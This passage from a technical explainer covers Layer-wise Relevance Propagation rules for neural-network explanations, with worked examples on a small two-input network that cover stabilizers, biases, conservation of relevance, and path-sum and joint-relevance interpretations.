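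For α = 2 and β = 1, this factor is 3. The absolute relevances in the small network add up to 5 at the output, 15 in the hidden layer and 45 at the input. Over sixteen layers, the depth of VGG-16, this sum could grow by a factor of up to 3^16, or about 43 million.

The actual growth is usually smaller, because a lower neuron can receive positive and negative messages that cancel. No messages cancel in the small network. The input x1 raises h1, which has positive relevance, and lowers h2, which has negative relevance, so both messages to x1 are positive. The input x2 does the opposite, so both messages to it are negative.

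This growth can make the arithmetic inaccurate. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, so if the relevances reach tens of millions and the score is 5, rounding errors can be as large as the score.

Koenen and Wright explain that LRP-0 and LRP-ε magnify relevances, which in deep networks can approach the limits of what the computer can represent. They write that Bach and colleagues introduced LRP-αβ to prevent this.

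The two accounts are compatible because LRP-αβ limits the growth in absolute relevance at each neuron without removing it. If a neuron's positive contributions add up to P and its negative ones to −N, LRP-0 multiplies the absolute relevance by (P + N) / |P − N|. This factor has no upper limit, while the factor for LRP-αβ never exceeds α + β.

Which factor is larger depends on the neuron. When P is larger than N, the LRP-0 factor exceeds the LRP-αβ factor of 3 only if N is more than half of P. Under LRP-0, the neuron h2, with contributions of 3 and −2, has a factor of 5, but h1, with 4 and −1, has a factor of only 5/3. Over the whole network, LRP-0 raises the absolute relevance from 5 to 15, a third of what LRP-αβ produces. So α = 2 and β = 1 limits magnification when contributions nearly cancel, but can magnify relevance more than LRP-0 when there is little cancellation.

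### The z+ rule

Setting α = 1 and β = 0 stops the growth, because the factor 1 + 2β is then 1. Only positive contributions receive relevance:

R_{i←j} = z_ij⁺ / Σ_{i'} z_{i'j}⁺ · R_j

Samek and colleagues credit the name z+ to work on deep Taylor decomposition, which derives propagation rules from local approximations of the network. They note that Excitation Backprop, an explanation method developed separately, redistributes relevance in the same way.

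On the small network, the output sends all its relevance of 5 to h1, because h2's contribution is negative. The neuron h1 then sends all of it to x1, because x2's contribution is negative. The result is 5 for x1 and 0 for x2.

The explanation is clean, but it leaves out every effect that passes through h2, including the 2 of 10 units of relevance that x1 received under LRP-0 for reducing h2. The relevance of 0 for x2 is also hard to interpret, because an input with no connection to the network would receive the same value, yet a small increase in x2 lowers the output by five times that increase.

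Some papers write the rule with x_i · w_ij⁺ in place of z_ij⁺, so that it keeps positive weights instead of positive contributions. The two forms agree when all activations are zero or positive, as they always are after a ReLU. They can differ at the input, where values can be negative. For example, an input of −1 with a weight of −3 contributes 3, which counts as positive under z_ij⁺. Under x_i · w_ij⁺, the input receives nothing through this connection because the weight is negative.

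### LRP-γ

LRP-γ favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. According to Samek, Arras and colleagues, the rule comes from Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, an overview of the method. It adds a multiple γ of each positive weight to that weight and then divides relevance as LRP-0 does:

R_{i←j} = x_i (w_ij + γ w_ij⁺) / Σ_{i'} x_{i'} (w_{i'j} + γ w_{i'j}⁺) · R_j

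Here w⁺ is the positive part of a weight. A positive weight becomes (1 + γ) times as large, while a negative weight stays the same. The change affects only the calculation of the shares, so the network's activations and output do not change.

With γ = 1, every positive weight doubles. The contribution of h1 to the output becomes 12 and that of h2 stays at −1, so the denominator is 11:

R_h1 = (12/11) · 5 ≈ 5.45

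R_h2 = (−1/11) · 5 ≈ −0.45

For h1, the modified contributions are 8 and −1, which add up to 7. For h2 they are −2 and 6, which add up to 4. The messages to the inputs are therefore

h1 to x1: (8/7) · 5.45 ≈ 6.23

h1 to x2: (−1/7) · 5.45 ≈ −0.78

h2 to x1: (−2/4) · (−0.45) ≈ 0.23

h2 to x2: (6/4) · (−0.45) ≈ −0.68

The result is about 6.46 for x1 and −1.46 for x2. Both inputs keep the signs they have under LRP-0, but the negative relevance is less than a third as large.

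With γ = 0 the weights don't change and the rule is LRP-0. To see what happens for large γ, divide the numerator and the denominator by γ. The original weights then become negligible and the share approaches

x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}⁺

As γ approaches infinity, the γ rule becomes the z+ rule if no activation is negative. On the small network, γ = 0.25 gives 8.09 and −3.09, γ = 10 gives 5.20 and −0.20, and γ = 100 gives 5.02 and −0.02. Montavon sets γ to 0.1 for his digit network and to 0.25 for VGG-16, and negative contributions still matter at these values.

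The rule also reduces how much cancellation magnifies relevance. Under LRP-0, h2 has shares of −2 and 3, which multiply the absolute relevance by 5. With γ = 1, its shares are −0.5 and 1.5, and the factor is 2. For a neuron with a positive total, no bias and non-negative inputs, the factor is always below 1 + 2/γ. This limit is 3 for γ = 1 and 9 for γ = 0.25, so a small γ still allows considerable growth.

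Unlike LRP-αβ, LRP-γ adjusts the negative part to the size of the negative contributions. If h2's weight on the output were −0.01, h2 would receive about −0.005 under LRP-γ with γ = 1, but −5.99 under LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1.

Negative totals remain a problem. For the earlier output neuron with contributions of 3 and −4, a γ of 1 changes these to 6 and −4. Their sum is now 2, but the score is still −1, so the relevances are −3 and 2, which have the wrong signs. With γ = 1/3, the contributions become 4 and −4, and the denominator is zero. Montavon's digit example avoids such cases by adding a ReLU to the output layer, which leaves positive scores unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

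Montavon uses one formula for LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ. It replaces each weight with a modified weight ρ(w) and adds ε to the denominator:

R_{i←j} = x_i ρ(w_ij) / (ε + Σ_{i'} x_{i'} ρ(w_{i'j})) · R_j

Setting ρ(w) = w gives LRP-0 or LRP-ε, and ρ(w) = w + γw⁺ with ε = 0 gives LRP-γ. A program can therefore switch between the three rules by changing two small functions. It can also combine them by using nonzero γ and ε in the same layer.

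### Rules for the input layer

All the rules so far give no relevance to a neuron with an activation of zero. This is reasonable for a hidden ReLU neuron, where zero means the neuron is off, but an input of zero may be a black pixel that matters. Several rules therefore treat the first layer differently. In the examples that follow, applying LRP-0 to the output layer gives the hidden neurons relevances of 6 and −1.

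The w² rule uses the squared weights and leaves out the inputs:

R_{i←j} = w_ij² / Σ_{i'} w_{i'j}² · R_j

Samek, Arras and colleagues credit the w² rule to a 2017 paper by Montavon and colleagues on deep Taylor decomposition, which derives it for inputs that can take any real value. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* uses it in the lowest layer of the Atari networks so that relevance can reach every pixel. The networks receive the games' black background as zero, so the z+ rule used in the higher layers would give the background no relevance.

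The weights into h1 are 2 and −1, with squares 4 and 1. The weights into h2 are −1 and 3, with squares 1 and 9. The input relevances are

R_x1 = (4/5) · 6 + (1/10) · (−1) = 4.7

R_x2 = (1/5) · 6 + (9/10) · (−1) = 0.3

Squaring removes the signs of the weights, so an input that suppresses a neuron receives a positive share of that neuron's relevance. The input x2 lowers h1 but receives 1.2 of its relevance, which brings x2's total to 0.3, compared with −5 under LRP-0. The shares depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every image, and two explanations can differ only if the relevances of the neurons above differ.

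The flat rule goes one step further and ignores the weights as well. It gives each of the n inputs of a neuron an equal share:

R_{i←j} = R_j / n

In the small network, h1 sends 3 to each input and h2 sends −0.5 to each, so both inputs receive 2.5. In any network whose first-layer neurons all connect to every input, the flat rule gives every input the same relevance, so it can't show which inputs mattered more. The rule is more useful in a convolutional network, where each neuron connects to a small patch. It spreads the neuron's relevance evenly over that patch, and the heatmap shows which regions matter without distinguishing the pixels inside a patch. Samek, Arras and colleagues recommend the rule for lowering the resolution of a heatmap.

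They credit the flat rule to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, but that paper's overview of rules lists earlier uses, including one by Bach and colleagues for an image classifier that was not a neural network. The Atari study applies the flat rule in the lowest layers, as an alternative to the w² rule.

### Inputs with known bounds

The z^B rule is for inputs that must lie within a known range, as pixel values do. The B refers to the box of permitted values. If l_i is the lowest possible value of input i and h_i the highest, the message is

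R_{i←j} = (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ_{i'} (x_{i'} w_{i'j} − l_{i'} w_{i'j}⁺ − h_{i'} w_{i'j}⁻) · R_j

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the positive and negative parts of the weight. Samek, Arras and colleagues credit this rule to the same 2017 paper as w². The formula is easier to read if we take the two signs separately. For a positive weight, the numerator is w_ij (x_i − l_i), the weight times the distance of the input from its lowest value. For a negative weight, it is w_ij (x_i − h_i), which is also positive or zero because the input can't exceed its highest value.

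An input therefore receives relevance if it makes the neuron more active than the least favourable permitted value would. A dark pixel with a negative weight receives relevance, for example, because a bright pixel in its place would have made the neuron less active.

The inputs of the small network have no natural bounds, but suppose that both must lie between 0 and 3. For h1, the numerators are 2 · (2 − 0) = 4 for x1 and −1 · (1 − 3) = 2 for x2. For h2, they are −1 · (2 − 3) = 1 and 3 · (1 − 0) = 3. The relevances are then

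R_x1 = (4/6) · 6 + (1/4) · (−1) = 3.75

R_x2 = (2/6) · 6 + (3/4) · (−1) = 1.25

The input x2 receives a relevance of 2 from h1 because its value of 1 suppresses h1 less than the permitted maximum of 3 would. The result depends on the bounds. If the range were −3 to 3, the same calculation would give about 4.92 and 0.08. For measurements without a fixed range, such as temperatures, the user would have to choose the bounds, and that choice would affect the explanation.

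For images, preprocessing determines the bounds. Montavon's digit images use −1 for black and 1 for white, so the bounds are −1 and 1. For VGG-16, he scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1, then subtracts each colour's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The red values then run from about −2.12 to 2.25, and zero stands for a medium red instead of black.

In Montavon's heatmap of a handwritten 3, two horizontal bars of background beside the digit are red, which means positive relevance. He explains that different pixels there would probably turn the 3 into an 8. The rule can also give pixels negative relevance, as in his castle photograph, where a traffic sign and a roof on the left appear in blue. The z^B shares are never negative, so this negative relevance must come from the layers above.

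### Results on the small network

The table lists the share of R_j that each rule sends to neuron i and the resulting input relevances. For w², flat and z^B, these relevances come from applying the rule only to the first layer and LRP-0 above it.

| Rule | Share of R_j sent to i | R_x1 | R_x2 | Total | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_ij / z_j | 10 | −5 | 5 | 15 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) | 5.83 | −2.5 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
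| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | α · z_ij⁺ / Σ z⁺ − β · z_ij⁻ / Σ z⁻ | 25 | −20 | 5 | 45 |
| z+ | z_ij⁺ / Σ z⁺ | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | x_i (w_ij + γw_ij⁺) / Σ x (w + γw⁺) | 6.46 | −1.46 | 5 | 7.92 |
| w² | w_ij² / Σ w² | 4.7 | 0.3 | 5 | 5 |
| flat | 1 / n | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| z^B, bounds 0 and 3 | (x_i w_ij − l_i w_ij⁺ − h_i w_ij⁻) / Σ (xw − lw⁺ − hw⁻) | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5 | 5 |

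## How relevance is lost or created on the way

Every rule except LRP-ε gave input relevances that add up to the output of 5, because the small network has no biases and each of its neurons receives contributions of both signs. Trained networks usually have biases, and some of their neurons may receive contributions of only one sign. The input relevances can then add up to more or less than the output.

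### Biases

A neuron's pre-activation z_j includes its bias b_j, so the contributions from the layer below add up to z_j − b_j. Under LRP-0, the messages therefore add up to

Σ_i R_{i←j} = Σ_i (z_ij / z_j) · R_j = ((z_j − b_j) / z_j) · R_j = (1 − b_j / z_j) · R_j

Bach and colleagues give this factor and say that the bias absorbs or injects the difference. If z_j is positive, a positive bias absorbs part of the neuron's relevance, while a negative bias makes the neuron pass on more relevance than it has.

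Suppose h1 has a bias of +1. Its pre-activation rises from 3 to 4, and the output becomes 2·4 − 1 = 7. The hidden relevances are 8 for h1 and −1 for h2. The factor for h1 is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, so h1 sends 6 of its 8 units to the inputs, as 8 to x1 and −2 to x2. Adding the messages from h2 gives totals of 10 for x1 and −5 for x2. These sum to 5, and the bias absorbs the other 2 units of the output's 7.

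With a bias of −1, the output is 3 and the factor is 3/2. The inputs again receive 10 and −5, a total of 5, which is now 2 more than the score. These amounts don't change because the relevance of h1 is twice its pre-activation as long as h1 is active, so the pre-activation cancels the denominator.

The factor can also be negative. If x2 is 5 and the bias is 3, the contributions to h1 are 4 and −5, and only the bias makes the neuron active. Its pre-activation is 2 and its relevance is 4, but its messages to the inputs are 8 and −10, which add up to −2. The negative sum is reasonable because the two inputs together lower the pre-activation.

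The simplest of the three common ways to treat the bias's relevance is to leave it out of the explanation and accept that the inputs' relevances don't add up to the score.

A second option is to count the bias as an extra input. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* models it as a neuron with a constant activation of 1 and a weight equal to the bias. This neuron receives a share of the relevance and keeps it, because it has no connections to a lower layer. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, uses the same notation and notes that the layer totals are equal without biases. The pixels receive the same relevance as under the first option, but the total is now complete: 10 − 5 + 2 = 7.

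The third option is to spread the bias's relevance over the inputs. Bach and colleagues divide the bias of a linear classifier equally among the inputs, and mention that the bias's relevance could be spread over the inputs in neural networks too. Another version omits the biases from the denominators, so that the inputs share the bias's relevance in proportion to their contributions. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) ignores the biases in the backward pass so that the relevances of all the points in a brain scan add up to the output.

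| Treatment of the +1 bias under LRP-0 | R_x1 | R_x2 | Bias | Sum of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out, or count it as an extra input | 10 | −5 | 2 | 5 |
| Spread it equally | 11 | −4 | 0 | 7 |
| Omit it from the denominator | 12.67 | −5.67 | 0 | 7 |

Both ways of spreading the bias have side effects. Equal spreading gives relevance even to an input of zero, which contributed nothing. Omitting the bias can bring back the small denominators that make LRP-0 unstable. For example, a neuron with contributions of 4 and −3.9 and a bias of 3 has a pre-activation of 3.1, but without the bias the denominator is only 0.1. Omitting the bias also gives every share the wrong sign when the contributions add up to a negative number and the bias alone makes the neuron active.

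Counting the bias as an extra input seems the safest choice, because it keeps the total correct without assigning the inputs relevance that comes from the bias. In the example with a bias of +1, the network outputs 2 when the input is zero. This equals the relevance of the bias, and the inputs account for the rise from 2 to 7. But this interpretation holds only if no neuron switches on or off between the zero input and the actual one. With a bias of −1, h1 is off at zero input and the network outputs 0, yet the relevance of the bias is −2.

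The size of the bias's share also depends on the rule. Under LRP-αβ, with the bias included in z_j⁺ and z_j⁻ as before, the messages add up to

Σ_i R_{i←j} = (1 − α · b_j⁺ / z_j⁺ + β · b_j⁻ / z_j⁻) · R_j

For h1 with a bias of +1, z_j⁺ is 5. With α = 2 and β = 1, the bias receives 2/5 of the neuron's relevance, compared with 1/4 under LRP-0 and 1/5 under the z+ rule. These shares can add up over many layers. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* finds that biases receive most of the score in VGG-16 under LRP-0.

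### The stabilizer

LRP-ε loses relevance even without biases. For a neuron with z_j ≥ 0, Bach and colleagues give the sum of the messages as

Σ_i R_{i←j} = (1 − (b_j + ε) / (z_j + ε)) · R_j

The constant ε appears beside the bias in the numerator, so it acts as an additional bias that exists only in the backward pass. With a bias of +1 and ε = 1, h1 has a pre-activation of 4 and a factor of 1 − 2/5, so the bias and ε each absorb a fifth of its relevance.

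However, the two losses mean different things. The bias is part of the network and affects the score, so the relevance it absorbs describes something about the prediction. The relevance that ε absorbs depends on the value the user chose for ε.

In the small network without biases, setting ε = 1 reduces total relevance from 5 at the output to 4.17 in the hidden layer and 3.33 at the inputs. The output neuron loses 0.83 and h1 loses 1.25. h2 has negative relevance, −0.83, and passes on only half of it, which raises the total by 0.42.

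If ε mostly absorbs negative relevance, the inputs' relevance can add up to more than the score, so a total above the score doesn't rule out large losses. Suppose h1 has a pre-activation of 100 and contributes 10 to the output, while h2 has a pre-activation of 0.1 and contributes −5, giving a score of 5. With ε = 0.1, h1 passes on almost all its relevance but h2 passes on only half, and the inputs receive a total of about 7.34.

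*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that relevance is conserved only if ε is negligible. If ε is much larger than the neuron's own total, z_j, the message is close to z_ij · R_j / ε and hardly depends on z_j. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which presents a version of LRP for many network types, describes the resulting scores as noisy and locally insensitive.

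### Neurons with contributions of only one sign

LRP-αβ has no stabilizer to absorb relevance, but its formula is defined only when every neuron has both positive and negative contributions. If a neuron has only positive ones, the negative fraction is 0/0. Programs usually drop this fraction, so the neuron passes on α times its relevance.

For example, a neuron might have contributions of 3 and 1 and a relevance of 4. With α = 2 and β = 1, the inputs receive 2 · (3/4) · 4 = 6 and 2 · (1/4) · 4 = 2. The total is 8, which is 4 more than the neuron's relevance, because there are no negative messages to cancel the excess. If all the contributions are negative, the neuron passes on −β times its relevance, so the inputs receive −4 in total.

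This error can compound from layer to layer. If x2 is 0 in the small network, h1 is 4, h2 is off and the output is 8. The output now has one positive contribution and no negative one, so it sends 16 to h1. The only contribution to h1 is also positive, so h1 sends 32 to x1, four times the output.

A neuron with hundreds of active inputs rarely has contributions of only one sign. But an average-pooling neuron after a ReLU layer always does, because it averages values that are zero or positive. Applying LRP-αβ with α = 2 to such a layer would double the relevance.

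*Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri) says that the literature does not state its assumption that a neuron receives both positive and negative contributions. The paper's fix, LRPN, uses the ordinary formula when both kinds are present. When only one kind is present, it ignores α and β and divides the relevance in proportion to the contributions. In the first example, LRPN would give the inputs 3 and 1, as LRP-0 does.

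In one worked example, a network's output of 6 is the sum of 8 from a hidden neuron and −2 from a direct connection to the first input. With α = 2 and β = 1, the hidden neuron receives a relevance of 12 and the first input receives −6. Because the hidden neuron has only positive contributions (2 from the first input, 1 from the second input and 1 from a bias), the unrepaired rule sends down 24 instead of 12, and the final total is 18 rather than 6. The repaired rule sends down 6, 3 and 3, so the two inputs and the bias end up with 0, 3 and 3, which add up to 6.

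The repair restores the total but can make individual relevances jump. Adding a contribution of −0.001 to the neuron with contributions of 3 and 1 changes its messages from 3 and 1 to 6, 2 and −4. Without the repair, the two positive messages would stay at 6 and 2, but before the change they would sum to 8 instead of 4. In a second example from Gibaru and Nyiri, a hidden neuron switches on and gives the output its first negative contribution. The output barely changes, but the relevances of the two inputs and the bias jump from 6, 2 and 2 to 22, −16 and 4.

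The z+ rule fails when a neuron has no positive contributions. The rule's denominator is then zero, and if the program returns zero for the undefined fraction, all the neuron's relevance disappears. For example, an output neuron with contributions of −3 and −1 has a score of −4 but sends no relevance to either input. LRPN would use the negative contributions and send −3 and −1.

An active ReLU neuron can't have this problem if the bias counts as a contribution, because its total is positive, so at least one term must be too. The problem matters more in networks whose hidden values can be negative, such as the image network ConvNeXt-Tiny, where Gibaru and Nyiri measured a large loss of relevance.

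### What conservation is worth

If an explanation conserves relevance, its values have the same unit as the score. If a logit is 7, for example, a region with a relevance of 2 accounts for 2 of those 7 units. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* says that conservation lets users interpret each input's relevance as its share of the prediction. Users can also compare relevance across layers, such as the summed relevance of a group of hidden neurons with that of an image region, since both are parts of the same total. The sum is also a quick check on the code, because a program that creates relevance at one-sided neurons will produce the wrong total.

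*HiLRP* goes further and treats conservation as the fundamental difference between a relevance map and a saliency heuristic. This fairly describes what the numbers mean, but it doesn't show that they identify the right inputs. A conserved explanation can be nearly arbitrary, as the example with relevances of 1000 and −995 showed. Gibaru and Nyiri, who make conservation a constraint in their theory, also say that their theorem doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

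Sarpong and Commey point out that layer-wise conservation implies completeness, meaning that the input attributions add up to a fixed total. LRP's main competitors, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, are also complete. DeepLIFT compares activations with those for a reference input, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients between a reference input and the actual one. According to Sarpong and Commey, the three methods differ in how they distribute the total.

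The correct total is also easy to restore afterward by rescaling. With ε = 1, the small network's inputs receive relevances of 5.83 and −2.5. Multiplying both by 1.5 gives 8.75 and −3.75, which add up to 5. The total at the inputs doesn't matter to a user who only wants to rank the pixels.

Losing relevance affects the ranking when some neurons lose a larger share than others. If every neuron in a layer passed on 80% of its relevance, the loss would only change the scale. LRP-ε removes a larger share from neurons with small totals, which may be desirable if those neurons mostly add noise. Missing relevance isn't an error in itself, but the user should know which biases, stabilizers or neurons account for it.

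### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gave up exact conservation to avoid dividing by small numbers. Their rule, R-LRP, replaces the pre-activation in the denominator with M_j, the number of inputs to neuron j:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / M_j) · R_j

The relevance of neuron i is the sum of its messages, multiplied by the fraction of the upper layer's neurons that i feeds into. This fraction is 1 in a fully connected layer. The rule has no parameters to tune, and M_j is never close to zero.

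In the small network, every M_j is 2. The output sends (6/2) · 5 = 15 to h1 and (−1/2) · 5 = −2.5 to h2. The input relevances are

R_x1 = (4/2) · 15 + (−2/2) · (−2.5) = 32.5

R_x2 = (−1/2) · 15 + (3/2) · (−2.5) = −11.25

They add up to 21.25, or 4.25 times the output. Nyiri and Gibaru call this conservation up to a factor that is the same for all inputs. This condition is very weak, because any set of numbers with a nonzero total can be scaled to add up to the output.

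The factor varies between neurons. A neuron's messages add up to its relevance times (z_j − b_j) / M_j, which is 3/2 for h1 and 1/2 for h2. R-LRP therefore gives more weight to neurons with large totals. Dividing its results by 4.25 gives 7.65 and −2.65, whereas LRP-0 gives 10 and −5.

The R-LRP result also depends on the scale of the hidden neurons. Doubling the weights into h1 and halving the weight from h1 to the output leaves the network's function unchanged, and LRP-0 still gives 10 and −5. R-LRP now gives 62.5 and −18.75, so the ratio between the inputs' relevances changes from about −2.9 to −3.3.

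Nyiri and Gibaru nevertheless obtained good results with R-LRP. They trained a network based on VGG-16 to distinguish cats from dogs, then set all but the most relevant input values in each test image to zero. With 15% of the values kept, the network classified 81% of the images correctly when R-LRP assigned the relevance, compared with 62% for the best of the other rules. On ResNet50, a deeper image network, LRP-ε caused numerical overflow unless ε was above 1, and above 1 its explanations were poor.

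These tests measure how well a method ranks the inputs, so losing the scale of the score doesn't hurt R-LRP's results. The competing methods were also single rules with fixed settings, although Nyiri and Gibaru say that users normally combine rules for the best results. The experiments suggest that exact conservation isn't necessary for finding useful pixels, but they don't show that giving it up caused the improvement.

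R-LRP itself needs conservation at the skip connections of ResNet50, where the relevance from two branches must be added. The branches can have very different scales, and Nyiri and Gibaru found that simply adding their relevance produced visible artifacts. They rescale the relevance in each branch to keep its total the same from top to bottom. This requires dividing by the branch's total relevance, which can be small, so they list skip connections as the one exception to their claim that R-LRP avoids such divisions.

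## Relevance over many layers: sums over paths and the link to gradients

A decomposition rule describes one step, in which a neuron passes relevance to the neurons directly below it. In a network with sixteen layers, computing a pixel's relevance takes sixteen such steps. If we combine these steps into one formula, every LRP explanation becomes a sum over the paths from the input to the output. For LRP-0, this sum is usually the input multiplied by the gradient.

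### The sum over all paths

Let v_ij be the share of R_j that the rule sends to neuron i, and let o be the output neuron. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden neuron j has the relevance v_jo · f(x), and input i receives the share v_ij of it. The relevance of the input is therefore

R_i = Σ_j v_ij · v_jo · f(x)

Each further layer adds one more sum and one more factor. If j, k, …, m run over the neurons of the hidden layers from bottom to top, then

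R_i = Σ_j Σ_k … Σ_m v_ij · v_jk · … · v_mo · f(x)

Each term belongs to one path, a chain with one neuron from every layer. The relevance of a path is the score multiplied by every share along the path, and the relevance of an input is the sum of the relevances of all paths that end at that input.

The small network has four paths. Under LRP-0 they carry the following amounts.

| Path | Share at the output | Share at the hidden neuron | Product | Relevance of the path |
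|---|---|---|---|---|
| f to h1 to x1 | 6/5 | 4/3 | 8/5 | 8 |
| f to h1 to x2 | 6/5 | −1/3 | −2/5 | −2 |
| f to h2 to x1 | −1/5 | −2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| f to h2 to x2 | −1/5 | 3 | −3/5 | −3 |

Adding the path relevances for each input gives 8 + 2 = 10 for x1 and −2 − 3 = −5 for x2, as before. The path relevances equal the four messages to the inputs because, with a single hidden layer, each of these messages corresponds to exactly one path. In a deeper network, one message combines many paths.

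As layers are added, the number of paths grows much faster than the number of connections. In a network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons, one output neuron has 784 · 256 · 128 paths to the inputs, or about 25.7 million. These paths use only about 234,000 connections. Another layer of 128 neurons would multiply the number of paths by 128 but add only 16,384 connections.

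All paths that reach a neuron from above continue downward with the same shares. The backward pass can therefore add up their contributions at that neuron and multiply the total by each share once, without listing the paths. This is the distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), applied at every neuron. The relevance R_j is the total contribution of all paths from the output down to j.

### Shares as probabilities

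With non-negative shares, the path formula describes the random walk mentioned earlier, in which a walker steps down from the output with the shares as probabilities. Each step depends only on where the walker is now, so the walk is a Markov chain. The probability of a path is the product of its shares, and the relevance of an input is the score multiplied by the probability that the walker ends at that input.

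For example, under the rule based on absolute values, the walker moves from the output to h1 with probability 6/7 and from there to x1 with probability 4/5. The path through h1 has probability 24/35, and the path to x1 through h2 has probability 1/7 · 2/5 = 2/35. The walker ends at x1 with probability 26/35, so x1 receives that fraction of the score of 5, or about 3.71. Over many layers, the endpoint of such a walk tends to depend less on where the walk started, which matters when we compare explanations for different classes.

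LRP-0 has no such walker, but its path products still add up to 1, and the total for any group of paths is still the sum of its members. This makes the assignment a signed measure, which is like a weight spread over the paths, except that some of the weight is negative. A group of paths can therefore have a total of zero without being irrelevant. For example, the path from h1 to x2 carries −2 and the path from h2 to x1 carries 2, so they sum to zero, although each of them affects the output.

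### Joint, marginal and conditional relevance

Xiong and colleagues base their normalized relevance measure on this analogy with probability. They scale the output relevances to add up to 1, so the relevances of all paths also add up to 1, and every other relevance is a sum over some of these paths.

The joint relevance of several neurons in different layers is the sum over all paths that pass through all of them. The marginal relevance of one neuron is the sum over all paths through that neuron. The conditional relevance of neuron a given neuron b is their joint relevance divided by the marginal relevance of b, or zero if b has zero relevance.

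A table of the four paths shows all of these quantities for the small network. Its entries are in units of the score, so dividing them by 5 gives the normalized values.

| | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths through h1 | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Paths through h2 | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | −5 | 5 |

The entries inside the table are joint relevances, and the totals are the marginal relevances that LRP normally reports. The conditional relevance of x1 given h1 is 8/6 = 4/3, which is the LRP-0 share. The conditional relevance of h1 given x1 is 8/10, so 80% of the relevance that reaches x1 comes through h1. The shares alone don't determine this number, because it also depends on each hidden neuron's relevance.

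The analogy with probability has limits when relevance can be negative, because adding a neuron from another layer to the set can then raise the joint relevance. For example, the marginal relevance of h1 is 6, but the joint relevance of h1 and x1 is 8. Xiong and colleagues describe joint relevance as falling when a neuron is added, just as an event's probability can only fall when a further condition is added.

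Xiong and colleagues also normalize each neuron's shares so that they add up to 1. This changes nothing for rules that already conserve relevance, but it turns LRP-ε shares back into LRP-0 shares, because rescaling cancels the stabilizer's common factor. The normalization therefore makes relevances comparable between layers by undoing the damping that LRP-ε applies to neurons with small totals.

A recurrent network that reads a series of 100 steps illustrates why comparability can matter. Every step has the same value except step 80, which determines the correct answer. Earlier inputs pass through more layers than later ones, so their paths are longer. With α = 1.5 and β = 0, each neuron passes on 1.5 times its relevance, and an input ten steps earlier gains an extra factor of about 58. As a result, relevance exploded at the early steps. After normalization, step 80 received by far the most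 relevance. The example is somewhat artificial because these settings break the condition α − β = 1, which was meant to prevent this growth, but a rule that creates relevance at one-sided neurons could cause the same distortion.

### What standard LRP and its relatives compute

The ordinary backward pass can compute any of these joint relevances with one change. At each layer where we have selected neurons, we set the relevance of all the others to zero before continuing. At the lowest such layer, we add up the relevance that the selected neurons received. We can stop there because the shares further down add up to 1.

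Xiong and colleagues prove that this gives the joint relevance. They identify the procedure as sum-product message passing, a standard algorithm for computing probabilities in models whose variables form a chain. Each of the algorithm's messages combines everything that arrives at a neuron, so it corresponds to a relevance R_j, not to an LRP message R_{i←j} between two neurons.

Several existing methods turn out to differ only in which neurons they select.

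| Method | Quantity it computes |
|---|---|
| Standard LRP | Joint relevance of one input and the output |
| Concept relevance | Joint relevance of one hidden neuron and the output |
| Concept relevance propagation | Joint relevance of one input, one hidden neuron and the output |
| Subgraph LRP | Relevance, given the output, of all paths that stay within a chosen set of neurons over several layers |

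Achtibat and colleagues introduced the two concept methods in 2023. In an image network, a "concept" is usually a channel, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. Their method first finds the channels with the most relevance for a prediction. For each channel, it finds the images in a collection that give it the highest relevance, which helps show what the channel responds to. It then propagates only that channel's relevance down to the pixels. On the small network, selecting h1 gives 8 for x1 and −2 for x2, as shown in the top row of the table.

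Subgraph LRP applies to graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and have a group of neurons for each node in every layer. It sums the relevance of only the paths that stay within the chosen nodes. A related method, Symbolic XAI, includes every path that visits the chosen nodes at least once. It does this by subtracting the relevance of the paths that avoid them from 1. The two methods can assign quite different values to the same part of a molecule, and the reason is easier to see from the paths than from the original algorithms.

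Concept relevance propagation uses the rows of the table, starting from a hidden neuron to find where its evidence lies. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* uses the columns, starting from an image region to find which hidden neurons carry its evidence. Gibaru and Nyiri applied this second approach to VGG-16 with the z+ rule, using 200 photographs of cats and dogs, each divided into the animal's head, its body and the background. In the median photograph, the head covered 21% of the area and received 51% of the pixel relevance. Half of the head's relevance came through 24 of the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer. Only three channels were among the ten leading channels for both the head and the body.

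These figures describe how the z+ rule routes relevance through the network. Gibaru and Nyiri note that the figures are not a causal test, which would require changing the channels and observing the output.

### A test against interventions

Xiong and colleagues did carry out such a test for joint relevance. They wanted to know whether two neurons with a high joint relevance really affect the output together. For a neuron a in one layer and b in a higher one, they measured the joint contribution

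C = f − f(without a) − f(without b) + f(without a and b)

The formula computes the effect that a has through b as the effect of removing a while b is present, minus the effect of removing a after b has been removed.

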